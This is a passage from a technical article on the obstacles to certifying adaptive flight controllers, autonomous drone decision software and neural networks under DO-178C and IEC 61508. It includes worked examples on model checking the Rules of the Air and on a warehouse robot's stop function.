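| Correct expected test results | Yes | The right answer depends on the inputs, the learned state, and whether learning has finished |
| Normal and robustness tests | Yes | Testers can't cover every combination of input and learned state |
| Worst-case use of memory and processing time | Yes | The worst case may occur in a learned state that nobody tested |
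| Structural coverage | Yes | It measures how much code the tests have run, not how many learned states they have covered |
| Tool qualification | Yes | Some tools would have to generate adaptive code or simulate all of its behaviour |
| Producing the compiled program and loading it on the target computer | No | The steps are the same |
| Following requirements, design and coding standards | Probably not | The same standards apply |
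| Keeping programs on a shared computer from interfering with one another | Probably not | The same protections apply |
| Explaining differences between actual and expected test results | Probably not | The work is the same once the expected result is known |

Jacklin had done a similar exercise in 2008 with 25 topics from DO-178B. He marked only six as harder: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the overall certification plan, and the development records.

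The two lists differ on traceability, which Jacklin thought no harder than usual, but they seem to be about different questions. A company could easily produce the traceability document for the one-gain controller, since each of the controller's two lines implements an obvious requirement. But the document would not show that the two lines together also produce a gain of 49 after a thousand hours, which nobody specified.

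The entry on memory and processing time is also less obvious than the rest, because updating one gain takes the same time whatever its value. But some adaptive networks add artificial neurons as they learn, and Langley's researchers warn that such a network could grow too large for the computer to finish its calculations in time.

### Moving the work from testing to analysis

Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that software assurance alone can't make an adaptive system safe. Their remedy is to settle more at the level of the whole system, before anyone writes the software requirements. They propose five safety objectives:

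1. Prove during development that the learning is stable and reaches a good solution.
2. Make sure that this remains true in operation, by limiting the inputs and learned values and monitoring the controller.
3. Let the adaptive part control the aircraft only when appropriate.
4. Prevent dangerous jolts when it takes over or hands back control.
5. Prevent it from learning noise, or drifting away from a good solution, when the flight gives it nothing useful to learn from.

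The one-gain controller shows why a proof made in development is not enough. Its proof was correct, but it assumed no disturbance and no delay. The study therefore recommends that engineers write down such assumptions and have the software check them in flight. Switching gains can also cause a jolt, because a learned gain can differ greatly from the fixed one it replaces. If the controller switched from a gain of 2 to 3.24 during a 1-degree error, the command would jump by more than 60 percent. The study suggests fading from one gain to the other and letting the adaptive part learn in the background before it takes over.

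Under the study's strategy, the company first builds a safety case, then derives system requirements from it, and finally applies DO-178C with its supplements on models and formal methods. The team considers DO-178B inadequate here because it relies too heavily on testing. The team wants engineers to rely more on proofs, and to use mathematical models to predict what a test should produce from a given learned state. The study is not FAA policy, but the team believes this approach fits the existing rules and needs no major change to them.

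Testers of ordinary software divide the inputs into groups that should behave alike and test a few from each. The team wanted to do the same with learned states but acknowledged that it knew of no technique for it. The groups are easy to find for the one-gain controller with a delay, which is unstable at gains below 1, stable between 1 and about 15, and unstable again above that. But a network may have hundreds of interacting weights, and nobody knew how to draw the corresponding boundaries. The team also had no equivalent of structural coverage to show how much of the learned state the evidence had covered.

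Other gaps are more practical. The available tools couldn't fully show that the compiled program meets its requirements or always finishes on time, and few developers knew how to use formal methods. The team ran out of resources before it finished analyzing the objectives, and it had not tried the approach on a real controller. The approach may well be compatible with the rules, but in 2016 nobody could have carried it out in full.

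### Why good documents would not be enough

Jacklin reports that some developers were more optimistic, arguing that existing methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. He agrees that a company could write all the required documents, but the standard has no measure of whether a plan for testing an adaptive controller is good enough. The FAA and the engineers it has approved must judge that, and they had no certified adaptive controller to compare the plan with.

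The usual measures of a good controller also stop working. Gain margin, for example, is the factor by which the gain could increase before the aircraft became unstable. With the tenth-of-a-second delay, the one-gain controller has a margin of about 6 when its gain is 2.41 and less than 5 when its gain is 3.24. With the constant disturbance, the margin shrinks until it disappears on the second day. Engineers can calculate the margin at any one moment, but the controller has no single margin to check against a requirement.

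Simulation is the main alternative to proof, and Jacklin expected it to be part of any certification. But the number of runs grows quickly with the number of parameters. Trying five values for each of three parameters takes 5³, or 125, runs. (The paper gives 243, which is 3⁵.) Ten parameters would take nearly ten million. NASA was working on programs that search for unstable combinations instead of trying every combination.

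Once a controller has removed nearly all of the error, the measurements contain little except noise, and it may start fitting its parameters to that noise. Engineers can keep the data informative by adding small control movements, though this makes the flight less steady, or they can switch the learning off when the error is small.

For critical functions, DO-178B favours redundancy through two differently built systems that calculate the same answer, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Two adaptive controllers may disagree even when both are working correctly, because they can reach the same result in different ways. If one channel had a gain of 2.41 and the other 3.24, a comparison of their commands would raise a false alarm.

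Ten years later, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) gave almost the same list, naming five gaps and crediting them to Jacklin's paper: design requirements, proofs of stability, standard simulations for comparing controllers, monitoring tools, and a certification plan. NASA had drafted some performance measures in 2009, but they still needed checking in simulations and flight tests.

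Nguyen considered stability analysis perhaps one of the biggest barriers, partly because the available proofs can be too conservative to be practical. The proof for the one-gain controller guarantees only that a 1-degree error will stay below 2.24 degrees, while the true peak is 1.41. This gap could lead engineers to reject a safe controller.

Nguyen also noted that pilots, like the controller, adapt. When NASA flew an adaptive system in a research programme in the mid-2000s, it encountered pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep amplifying each other. A stability proof that omits the pilot can't rule out these oscillations. He advised using as few adaptive parameters as possible and relying on established methods wherever they still apply.

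### Adaptive control in service

Adaptive control has a long history in military and experimental aircraft, with some discouraging results. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe the X-15, a rocket plane of the 1950s and 1960s, as one of the earliest aircraft to use it. Nguyen cites the crash of an X-15 as an example of what can happen when a control system lacks robustness.

The most prominent success of adaptive control is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Boeing used adaptive control in the production version, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. In a lecture, Hovakimyan dates this work and the flights of the X-36, an unstable, tailless research aircraft, to the late 1990s and early 2000s. These programmes showed that engineers could do without aerodynamic wind-tunnel tests, which Boeing estimated would cost 8 to 10 million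 dollars.

Hovakimyan also reports that the methods worked only for conditions that changed slowly. Faster learning made the control signal oscillate and left less tolerance for delay, and finding the best learning rate took many expensive simulations. Hovakimyan helped develop L1 adaptive control, a newer method meant to correct these faults, and so had an interest in stressing them. But Jacklin independently reports the same conflict between fast learning and stability.

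The bomb shows that adaptive control can work in a mass-produced weapon, but it is weak evidence for an airliner. It carries no one and flies once, for about a minute. In the one-gain example, a minute of constant disturbance brings the gain only to 2.8, and the dangerous oscillation takes more than a day to appear. Military users may also accept some failures in restricted airspace that would be unacceptable in civilian airspace, as Jacklin notes.

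Civil aviation had no equivalent success. Jacklin in 2008, Wilkinson and colleagues in 2016 and Nguyen in January 2018 all reported that no commercial aircraft used a certified adaptive flight controller, not counting gain schedules. It is unclear whether any authority has approved one since. In November 2026, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* still cited the unpredictable behaviour that NASA's programme had found in unexpected flight and fault conditions.

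## When software makes the pilot's decisions

Nobody has written down much of what software should do when it replaces a pilot, because everyone assumed a trained person would be flying. This problem is different from the one a self-adjusting controller poses, and it arises even if the software never learns.

On an aircraft with a crew, the requirements for low fuel stop at a warning because the pilot's training covers what to do next. With nobody aboard, the software has to make that decision, which those requirements don't cover. It could continue, turn back, or divert to a nearer airport with a shorter runway and a storm approaching.

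*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) pointed out that the manufacturer of an unmanned aircraft has to show that the software acting in the pilot's place is safe. Regulators had not yet settled how manufacturers should show this.

### What pilots know without being told

In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) studied what would happen if software replaced one of an airliner's two pilots. Existing automation performs narrow tasks, mostly within one subsystem, and the pilots coordinate these tasks to carry out the flight. Much of the knowledge they use is tacit, gained through training and experience but never fully written down.

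The second pilot also gives a second opinion. Software replacing that pilot would have to recognise a doubtful command, question it, and give a reason. In several crashes, the pilot flying misread the situation and persisted despite the instruments and the rest of the crew. It is hard to imagine a testable requirement for persuading such a pilot. Alves and colleagues think that only simulation, experiment and experience can validate this kind of dialogue.

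Today's automation disconnects when it meets conditions beyond its certified ability, and safety analyses mostly treat this as safe. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The recommended procedure for pilots is to hold pitch and thrust constant. Software could do the same, but Alves and colleagues say nobody could certify it as safe, because at high altitude there is no safe way to fly without airspeed data. They would relax the certification requirements for such emergencies. They acknowledge that developers might then use the exemption to avoid proving difficult cases, and that the software might enter its emergency mode when it shouldn't.

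Some clearly written requirements are impossible to test. *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse* (Schumann and He, 2020), a NASA report on gaps in software assurance, gives the example of a requirement that a system keep its battery at 10 volts or more "in all unforeseen circumstances". Testers cannot verify this because they cannot list the unforeseen circumstances.

### Three assumptions about hazards

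Fisher and colleagues find that current approaches to certification often make three assumptions:

1. The set of potential hazards is finite.
2. Engineers can identify all of them beforehand.
3. The set will not change during the system's life.

The fuel computer nearly satisfies all three. It has a limited number of pumps, valves and gauges, and engineers can consider how each might fail and plan a response.

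Nobody will think through every situation that a drone delivering parcels across a city could meet. Even if only 20 things mattered to its safety, such as a crane on the route, a strong crosswind or a weak radio link, and each were either present or absent, they could occur in about a million combinations. The city will also change after the drone enters service. If the drone learns, its own behaviour may change too and create new hazards.

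Engineers have never been able to list every situation a crewed aircraft might face, and pilots have dealt with the ones they left out. When United Airlines flight 232 lost all its hydraulics in 1989, the pilots controlled the aircraft by varying the thrust of the engines. The list for an unmanned aircraft may leave out no more than the list for an airliner, but nobody is aboard to deal with what is missing.

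Fisher and colleagues warn that if regulators keep these assumptions, they will confine autonomous systems to the most static environments. Their example is a household robot with healthcare duties, which would have to deal with situations its designers could not list.

### The kinds of software that make decisions

The obstacles also depend on how the software reaches its decisions. In a 2015 report for NASA, Bhattacharyya and colleagues classified the intelligent and adaptive algorithms proposed for civil aviation and identified certification gaps for each class. The table summarises a similar survey from 2020 by Schumann and He, which covers spacecraft as well as aircraft.

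| Kind of software | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Follows if-then rules that engineers wrote beforehand | Each rule is easy to read, but it is hard to show that a large set is correct and consistent |
| Plan execution | Carries out a stored sequence of actions, depending on the state of the system | The difficulty grows when the software changes plans or builds its own |
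| Discrete search | Tries combinations of choices, for example to build a plan | It has no fixed limit on running time and usually claims more memory as it runs |
| Numerical optimisation | Improves a solution step by step, for example a flight path | Nobody can say when it will finish, and it may miss the best solution |
| Statistical estimation | Works out the likely state of the system from sensor readings | Many methods run in fixed time, but some use random numbers, so a run may not be repeatable |
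| Learning before use | Runs simple code with numbers set by training | The knowledge is in the numbers, not the code |
| Learning in operation | Changes itself after it enters service | It may have no limit on time or memory, and is in general very hard to verify |

Time limits matter because flight software usually runs each component at a fixed rate. A component that runs 80 times a second must finish each run within 12.5 milliseconds, but a planner may need far longer for some searches. Designers can stop the search at a deadline, but they then need a requirement for what the aircraft does without a plan.

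Alves and colleagues are more optimistic about searches that succeed. A planner searches a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, so its answer is correct if the model is valid and complete, and they consider this a tractable problem. Engineers still have to get the model right, because a search that works correctly can return an unsafe plan if the model leaves something out. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h, has an hour of fuel left, and needs to reach an airport 90 km away. A planner whose model omits wind will calculate a flight of 54 minutes and approve the route. With a headwind of 20 km/h, the flight takes more than 67 minutes, and the drone runs out of fuel on the way.

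Rule-based software has the best precedent in TCAS, which airliners already carry. It warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Schumann and He class it as a typical rule-based system with many features of an autonomous one, though it too was difficult to verify. But TCAS has one narrow task, and the pilots still make all the other decisions.

### When the behaviour is in the rules

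A rule-based system usually has two parts: a file of rules and a general program, or engine, that reads them. The engine can be very short:

`for each rule: if its condition is true, carry out its action and stop`

Two tests, one with a true condition and one with a false one, give full structural coverage of this rule engine. They show almost nothing about how the aircraft will behave, because its behaviour depends on the rules. A neural network poses the same problem because its behaviour depends on its weights, but an engineer can at least read a rule and judge whether it is sensible.

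Judging the rules together is harder than judging each one alone. Suppose one rule requires a drone to turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on, and another requires it to make all turns to the left near an airfield. Both come from the British Rules of the Air, and each passes its own test. When a drone meets an aircraft head-on near an airfield, both rules apply, and the drone follows whichever comes first in the file. Swapping their order would reverse the turn, even though the rules themselves and the engine stayed the same.

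The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. The larger of the two drone programs in Webster and colleagues' 2011 study had 44 rules, called plans, each with a condition and a list of actions. These can be combined into 946 pairs and 13,244 groups of three. Many of these combinations can never conflict, but someone has to establish which ones.

DO-178C's provision for verifying data files separately suits a table of fuel limits better than a file of rules. A new rule may interact with all the old ones, so the company has to reconsider the whole file. To check the file, it needs a requirement that specifies how the rules should behave together.

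NASA uses an engine called PLEXIL to execute plans on many of its space and aeronautics missions. According to Schumann and He, the engine is relatively easy to verify because it is small and does not allocate extra memory while running. Traditionally, people develop the plans on the ground, so they can check each one before sending it. If the aircraft builds its own plans, they do not exist when the authority examines the software. The company then has to verify the planner and its model, or have something check each plan in flight.

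### Turning the Rules of the Air into logic

Webster, Fisher and their collaborators, most of them at the University of Liverpool, tried to write some of the missing requirements. British guidance at the time required an unmanned aircraft to be as safe as a crewed one, to behave equivalently, and to be transparent to other airspace users. The group started with the Rules of the Air because human pilots have to follow them.

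The 2007 edition is about 15,000 words long, and many of its rules depend on vague ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. For their 2011 study, Webster and colleagues chose three fairly clear rules: the two turning rules above and a ban on taxiing without permission.

The researchers chose the two turning rules partly because the rules can conflict. Their formula for left turns resolves the conflict by applying only when no object is approaching, an exception that is absent from the rule as they quote it. Giving priority to avoiding a collision is sensible, but the researchers made a decision that a pilot would otherwise have made in flight. They also noticed that many rules implicitly rely on what pilots call airmanship, the judgement not to obey a rule when doing so would be dangerous.

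Webster, Cameron and colleagues published the group's larger study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, in 2014. It covers 23 properties of the Executive, a program that makes the high-level decisions for a simulated drone. Seven properties come straight from the Rules of the Air, and an eighth is a second version of one of these. The group derived the other 15, which concern airmanship, from interviews with experts.

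The Executive's designers describe it as having beliefs, goals and plans, but stress that these terms are metaphors. A belief is a stored fact, such as the current fuel level, and a plan is a rule with a trigger, a condition and some actions. The Executive repeatedly polls seven other components for updates, including the fuel system, the route planner, the radio link to air traffic control, and a sensor that detects other aircraft. It then decides what the drone should do, and the flight control system works out how to move the controls.

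The group examined the Executive by model checking, which explores every sequence of events that a program and a model of its surroundings allow. The tool reports any sequence that breaks a property. The properties need a logic that can express time, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or at some later time".

Some of the airmanship properties would seem too obvious to include in a pilot's manual. One requires the Executive to stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete, because a program may keep going unless this is specified.

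Translating a requirement into a formula can change it considerably, as other properties show. The experts said that a pilot must pay attention to air traffic control. The corresponding formula, □◇*polled*, means that the Executive will always eventually poll the radio component again. It sets no time limit, so a program that polled once a day would satisfy it. Six similar formulas cover the other components.

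The weather rule became too strict when it was written as a formula. The rule forbids a pilot to set off for certain airfields if there is no radio contact and the forecast is bad. Under the formula, once these conditions hold, the drone must stay parked at all later times, even if the fog clears after an hour. Another formula requires the Executive to pursue its mission until it is complete, even if completing it has become impossible, which would be poor airmanship in a pilot. The group made that choice knowingly for its prototype and noted that it might be better to let the program abandon the mission.

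### Three collision rules, one formula

Three of the seven Rules of the Air in the 2014 study concern collisions, and all three became the same formula:

□(*intruder* → ◇*avoiding*)

Here *intruder* means that the Executive has recorded another aircraft on a collision course, and *avoiding* means that it has recorded a switch to its emergency-avoidance phase. The formula means that whenever the Executive records an intruder, it will eventually switch to avoiding it. The rules require more than this, and the rest is covered by assumptions about other components.

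| Rule, in brief | What the formula leaves out | Assumption that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | The direction of the turn | The planner will produce a route to the right, around the intruder |
| The commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control | Every measure except changing phase | The Executive can do nothing else to avoid a collision |
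| An aircraft must not fly so close to another as to create a danger of collision | The distance between them | The sensor will detect every intruder, and the planner will always choose routes that avoid other aircraft |

The group states these assumptions openly. It also assumes that the flight control system will follow the route correctly and, for the model checking, that the sensors are always accurate. The sensors were accurate in the simulator because they had access to the real positions.

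Suppose the sensor misses a small glider. The Executive never records an intruder, so the left side of the formula is false and the whole formula is true. The drone can fly straight into the glider without violating the property. The property also holds if the planner turns the drone left into the intruder's path, because the Executive has still changed phase.

Another gap is that "eventually" sets no time limit. The formula would still hold if the Executive took a minute to respond, but two aircraft closing at a combined 300 knots cover 20,000 feet in about 40 seconds. Webster and colleagues recognise that some rules need time limits, and suggest tools that can check, for example, that something happens within five seconds.

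The group proved that the decision program responds to every warning, but most of collision avoidance happens outside that program.

### Adding distances to the model

One of the Rules of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The researchers assumed the same distance would be safe between aircraft. Their ordinary model included only messages from the sensor, not distances, so they built another with positions, speeds and headings.

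Researchers modelled an encounter in which an intruder flies straight at a drone and never changes course. The drone detects it at 20,000 feet, turns right, and later turns back. The two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet in the model, but the same manoeuvre brought them within 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator.

The model had let the drone change heading instantly. When the researchers added the turn rate from the simulator, 0.83 degrees per second, the closest distance between the aircraft in the model fell to 929 feet. They then checked about a thousand sensor ranges, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, and found that the aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet apart.

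The comparison with the simulator is one of the study's best features because it exposed an assumption that nobody had examined. But the corrected model still overstates the distance by 109 feet, so it is not the conservative model that DO-178C's formal methods supplement requires. The margin at 20,000 feet is larger than this error, but Webster and colleagues give no simulator result for the shortest range, where the margin should be smallest.

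A simple model can sometimes provide a stronger check than a detailed one. If the sensor can send only two messages, "intruder" or "no intruder", a model checker can try both at every step and cover everything the Executive might receive, whereas a realistic model of one head-on encounter covers only that encounter. The group therefore recommends using several models, from simple to detailed.

### What test flights missed

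The clearest success of the 2014 study was finding a mistake in how the Executive handled fuel readings. The program received three readings during a mission but deleted only two of them. An old reading could therefore remain in memory beside a new one, and the Executive might use the old one to approve a route.

Simulated flights had not revealed the mistake because the drone always carried enough fuel for either reading to lead to the same decision. The model checker found it in under six minutes, after exploring 28 states of the program. The researchers added one instruction to delete the leftover reading and ran the check again. This time it had to explore all 365 possible states, which took nearly two hours. The method's main limit is that adding more behaviour can multiply the number of states.

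NASA had met a similar problem in May 1999, when its Remote Agent software took control of the Deep Space 1 probe and planned and carried out its own activities. The software stopped during the experiment because of a deadlock, in which part of a program waits for something that can no longer happen. One part had checked for an event, found that it had not occurred, and prepared to wait for it. The event then occurred just before that part began waiting, so it missed the signal.

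Ground tests had never produced this timing. If such a coincidence happens once in 10,000 runs, a series of 1,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A model checker tries both orders of events, however rare one of them is. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used model checking to find the same kind of mistake in another part of the program. Webster and colleagues cite that work as a success for the kind of model they used.

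Any programmer would agree that software should not deadlock or keep outdated fuel readings, so recognizing these two mistakes did not require unwritten knowledge about flying. Model checking is very good at finding rare violations of such requirements, but it does not supply the requirements that only a pilot would think of.

### What an authority could accept

The strongest candidates are simple properties of the Executive. One is that the drone never taxis unless the Executive has recorded permission to taxi. This property contains no "eventually" and means nearly the same thing as the original rule. If the model checker had covered every possible message from the radio, an authority could reasonably accept the result in place of many tests.

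Before that, the company would need to qualify the tool. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that their model checker had not been qualified. Someone independent would also have to confirm that each formula has the same meaning as its rule, and the weather formula shows why this check is needed.

The collision formula could contribute to the safety argument if the company turned the formula's assumptions into requirements for other components. The sensor would have to detect gliders at a stated range, the planner would have to turn the drone right, and each requirement would need its own evidence. Authorities are used to safety arguments divided this way, but most of the evidence for this drone would still be missing. For instance, the distance study used a placeholder sensor that reported anything within range.

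One advantage of the Executive's design is that a reviewer can see which stored facts and plan led to a decision. Fisher and colleagues show why this matters with a speeding car. The car may have the wrong speed limit stored, or it may be speeding to avoid an accident. A certifier would judge these cases differently, although the car's movements could be identical.

None of this would justify approving the Executive as a replacement for a pilot. The group calls its airmanship properties a representative sample, "in no way intended to be exhaustive", and it had no measure of how many were missing. Pilot licensing tests are another possible source of properties. The group also assumed that a remote pilot could take over at any moment, so a person could still handle whatever the 23 properties left out.

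### A learning drone under the existing standard

A more ambitious proposal combines unwritten requirements with software that keeps learning. *Towards DO-178C Certification of Adaptive Learning UAV Agents* (2020) claims that the current DO-178C process is enough to certify a drone that learns from experience. The drone would neutralise rogue drones near civil airports. Its software would use a cognitive architecture, a general framework for combining functions such as memory, reasoning and learning in one program.

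The proposal identifies four difficulties: whether the functions are complete, correct, and testable, and how to handle adaptation. It proposes using a qualified tool and the DO-178C supplements on models and formal methods. These could help with correctness and testing, as they could for an adaptive flight controller.

Completeness is harder, because someone would have to write down when the drone should abandon a chase, how close it may come to an airliner, and where a disabled drone may fall. The supplements do not help with that. The 2020 article was only a plan for a dissertation, with a field test and completion due by the end of 2022. It is unclear whether the work produced evidence that an authority accepted.

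## What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

DO-178C does not mention artificial intelligence, so the planners of that learning drone faced no rule against it. IEC 61508 mentions it in one line of a table of software techniques. That line may only advise against one old use of AI, though many engineers read it as a ban on AI in safety systems.

### From a hazard to a SIL

IEC 61508 is about safety functions, which are automatic actions that bring equipment to a safe condition or keep it there. For example, when the pressure in a chemical reactor climbs too high, a sensor detects it and a controller closes a valve. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, explains how engineers decide how dependable such a function must be. They list the hazardous events, estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, and compare that risk with the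 acceptable level. The safety function must be dependable enough to reduce the risk to that level.

The standard sorts the answers into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure of failure depends on how often the function has to act.

| SIL | Acts less than once a year: chance of failing when needed | Acts more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
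| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the reactor's pressure would become dangerous once every two years, and the company will accept an accident once in 400 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005, which puts it at SIL 2.

The table stops at SIL 4 because nobody may claim higher safety integrity for a single system. The first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), set the lower limits for failure at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Aviation authorities use the same hourly figure for catastrophic failures.

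Engineers can calculate whether the sensor, controller and valve fall within the band, but not whether the software does. The SIL therefore also determines how strictly the company must develop the software.

### How the tables rate techniques

Part 3 of the standard, on software, contains tables of techniques for each stage of development. At each SIL, a technique is highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or unrated. In an extract that Lundteigen gives, a strongly typed programming language, whose compiler catches many misuses of data, is highly recommended at all four SILs. Static analysis of error-prone language features is unrated at SILs 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SILs 3 and 4.

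A company can depart from these ratings, by leaving out a highly recommended technique or using one that is not recommended, but it has to record its reasons while planning the safety work and get the assessor to agree. The assessor often comes from an independent certification company, such as one of the German TÜV organisations.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European railway standard also known as EN 50716, is more explicit about the consequences of a company's choice of techniques. It lists approved combinations. If a company uses one, the assessor has to accept the choice and checks only that the company applied the techniques correctly. If the company uses a different combination and can justify it, the assessor "may find this acceptable".

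An applicant may still use a technique that IEC 61508 marks "not recommended", but loses any assurance of acceptance and depends on the assessor's judgement. For AI, assessors have had little on which to base that judgement. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband and Schäbe wrote that they knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. Braband worked for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, so they would have been well placed to hear of one.

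### One line about artificial intelligence

The disputed line on artificial intelligence is in IEC 61508's table on software architecture. Its wording and ratings have changed less there than in the railway standards derived from IEC 61508.

| Standard | Wording | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, 1998 | Artificial intelligence – fault correction | None at SIL 1; not recommended at SILs 2 to 4 |
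| IEC 61508-3, 2010 | Artificial intelligence – fault correction | None at SIL 1; not recommended at SILs 2 to 4 |
| EN 50128, 2011 (railways) | Artificial intelligence – fault correction | Not recommended at SILs 1 to 4 |
| EN 50716, 2023 (replaced EN 50128) | Artificial intelligence and machine learning | Not recommended at SILs 1 to 4 |

The next line in each table, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same ratings.

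Most writers have read the line as covering AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post for Analog Devices, says that AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and gives excessive complexity as a main objection. Perez Cerrolaza et al. (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for safety critical system*, likewise say that the IEC and railway standards do not recommend AI techniques. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and claims that IEC 61508 "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures and has held back its use in cleaner energy.

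Braband and Schäbe read the line more narrowly. They point to Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques and is quite favourable to AI. According to Part 7, AI can efficiently support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision, with rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications". They conclude that the line concerns a control system that uses AI to respond to its own faults, which would make the system unpredictable. They argue that AI that does the system's ordinary work is a feature, not a reaction to a fault.

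The text favours the narrow reading. Rules derived from specifications describe the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s much better than they describe neural networks, which engineers train because they can't write the rules. The neighbouring line, on dynamic reconfiguration, also supports this reading. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving a system's functions onto the hardware that still works after some of it fails. In both cases, the safety system would be repairing itself in operation, when nobody can check the repair. A network that recognises people in camera images does not repair itself. Strictly, neither does the one-gain flight controller, which adjusts a number to suit the aircraft but does not change its own computer.

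But an applicant who wins this argument gains little, because the rest of Part 3 still applies. Lundteigen flatly concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, and her reasons have nothing to do with fault correction. They concern properties that another annex expects of safety software:

- **A correct specification.** The specification of a trained system is only implicit in its training data.
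- **Freedom from design faults.** Nobody can review a trained network as they would review ordinary code.
- **Simplicity.** Engineers should be able to understand a safety function well enough to verify it fully, and trained networks are not very transparent.
- **Predictable behaviour.** A network may respond unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete.

IEC 61508 lets a company depart from a recommendation if the assessor agrees, so it is too strong to say that the text "does not permit" AI. In practice, though, the phrase is about right at SIL 2 and above. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), reaches a similar but milder conclusion, that AI methods differ so much from the recommended ones that developers will need alternative safety arguments.

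The narrow reading no longer holds in railways, because the successor to EN 50128 explicitly names machine learning. EN 50128 itself had the old wording and, as AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* explains, required a rationale from anyone who used a technique it advised against. The committee might not have needed new wording if the old wording had clearly covered machine learning.

### A robot that has to stop for people

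A company plans to run 100 mobile robots in warehouses where people also work. Each robot operates for 5,000 hours a year, so the fleet accumulates 500,000 hours. The company will accept one serious injury from failed collision avoidance in 40 years, which is one in 20 million hours. If one collision in ten causes a serious injury, collisions may happen ten times as often, or once in 2 million hours. That is a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so collision avoidance needs SIL 2. (All the numbers here are invented.)

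The robot steers with a neural network that recognises people in camera images and plans a path around them. If the network also performs the safety function, the company faces all the difficulties Lundteigen describes. It would have to specify what a person looks like from every angle, in any clothing, and partly hidden behind a pallet.

Engineers usually avoid this by dividing the work. The network keeps steering, but it gets no SIL. A separate stop function gets SIL 2, and it uses a laser scanner, a conventional safety controller and the brakes. Its requirement depends on the stopping distance:

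distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

If the robot travels at *v* = 1.5 metres per second, takes *t* = 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at *a* = 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres to stop. A person walking towards it covers about two metres in that time. The robot must therefore stop whenever the scanner detects anything within 3.2 metres ahead, plus a margin for measurement error. This requirement does not refer to people, and engineers can write it down, test it and trace it to a few lines of code.

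The hardware calculation is also routine. If the scanner fails dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the controller at 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes at 1 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well below the target. The robot will stop even if the network misclassifies a person as a shadow. The company must still show that the network cannot interfere with the stop, for instance by switching the scanner to a smaller zone or using up the controller's processing time.

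The scanner reduces the robot's performance. It can't tell a person from a sheet of plastic, so the robot stops for both. The robot also stops for people the network detects walking away. Going faster makes this much worse. At 3 metres per second the robot needs 3.9 metres to stop, more than three times as far, even before allowing for anyone's movement. It would make little progress in a busy aisle. The network may be good enough to guide the robot safely past people at that speed, but the company gets no benefit because the scanner stops the robot first.

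A more serious problem arises where stopping is dangerous. Suppose a sheet of plastic blows in front of the robot while it is crossing a forklift lane. The stop function works as specified and leaves the robot in the path of the next truck. To decide whether to drive on, the robot would have to tell plastic from a person, an ability the engineers had kept out of the safety function.

In a warehouse, the company can change the surroundings, perhaps by adding a signal that holds the trucks until the crossing is clear. Nobody can do that for a car on a motorway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its monitor needs another controller to hand over to.

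### Early attempts to admit neural networks

Some researchers wanted to put neural networks inside the safety function itself. In 2001 Paulo Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related neural networks, and the development practices that might support them, for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In 2003 Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York complained that networks seldom got beyond advisory roles because nobody had an analytical method for certifying them. Their paper *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* set out what a developer would have to show. Their criteria are easy to apply to the robot's camera network.

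| Criterion | What it would mean for the robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The network has learned the right function | It reports a person whenever one is in the way | Someone has to define "person" and "in the way" for images |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | The same image always gives the same answer | Freezing the weights makes it repeatable, but not predictable for new images |
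| It tolerates faults in its inputs | It copes with a dirty lens or a dead camera | Engineers have to list the faults |
| It does not produce hazardous outputs | It never reports a clear path when someone is there | "Clear" is a perfectly normal output, and is dangerous only when it is wrong |

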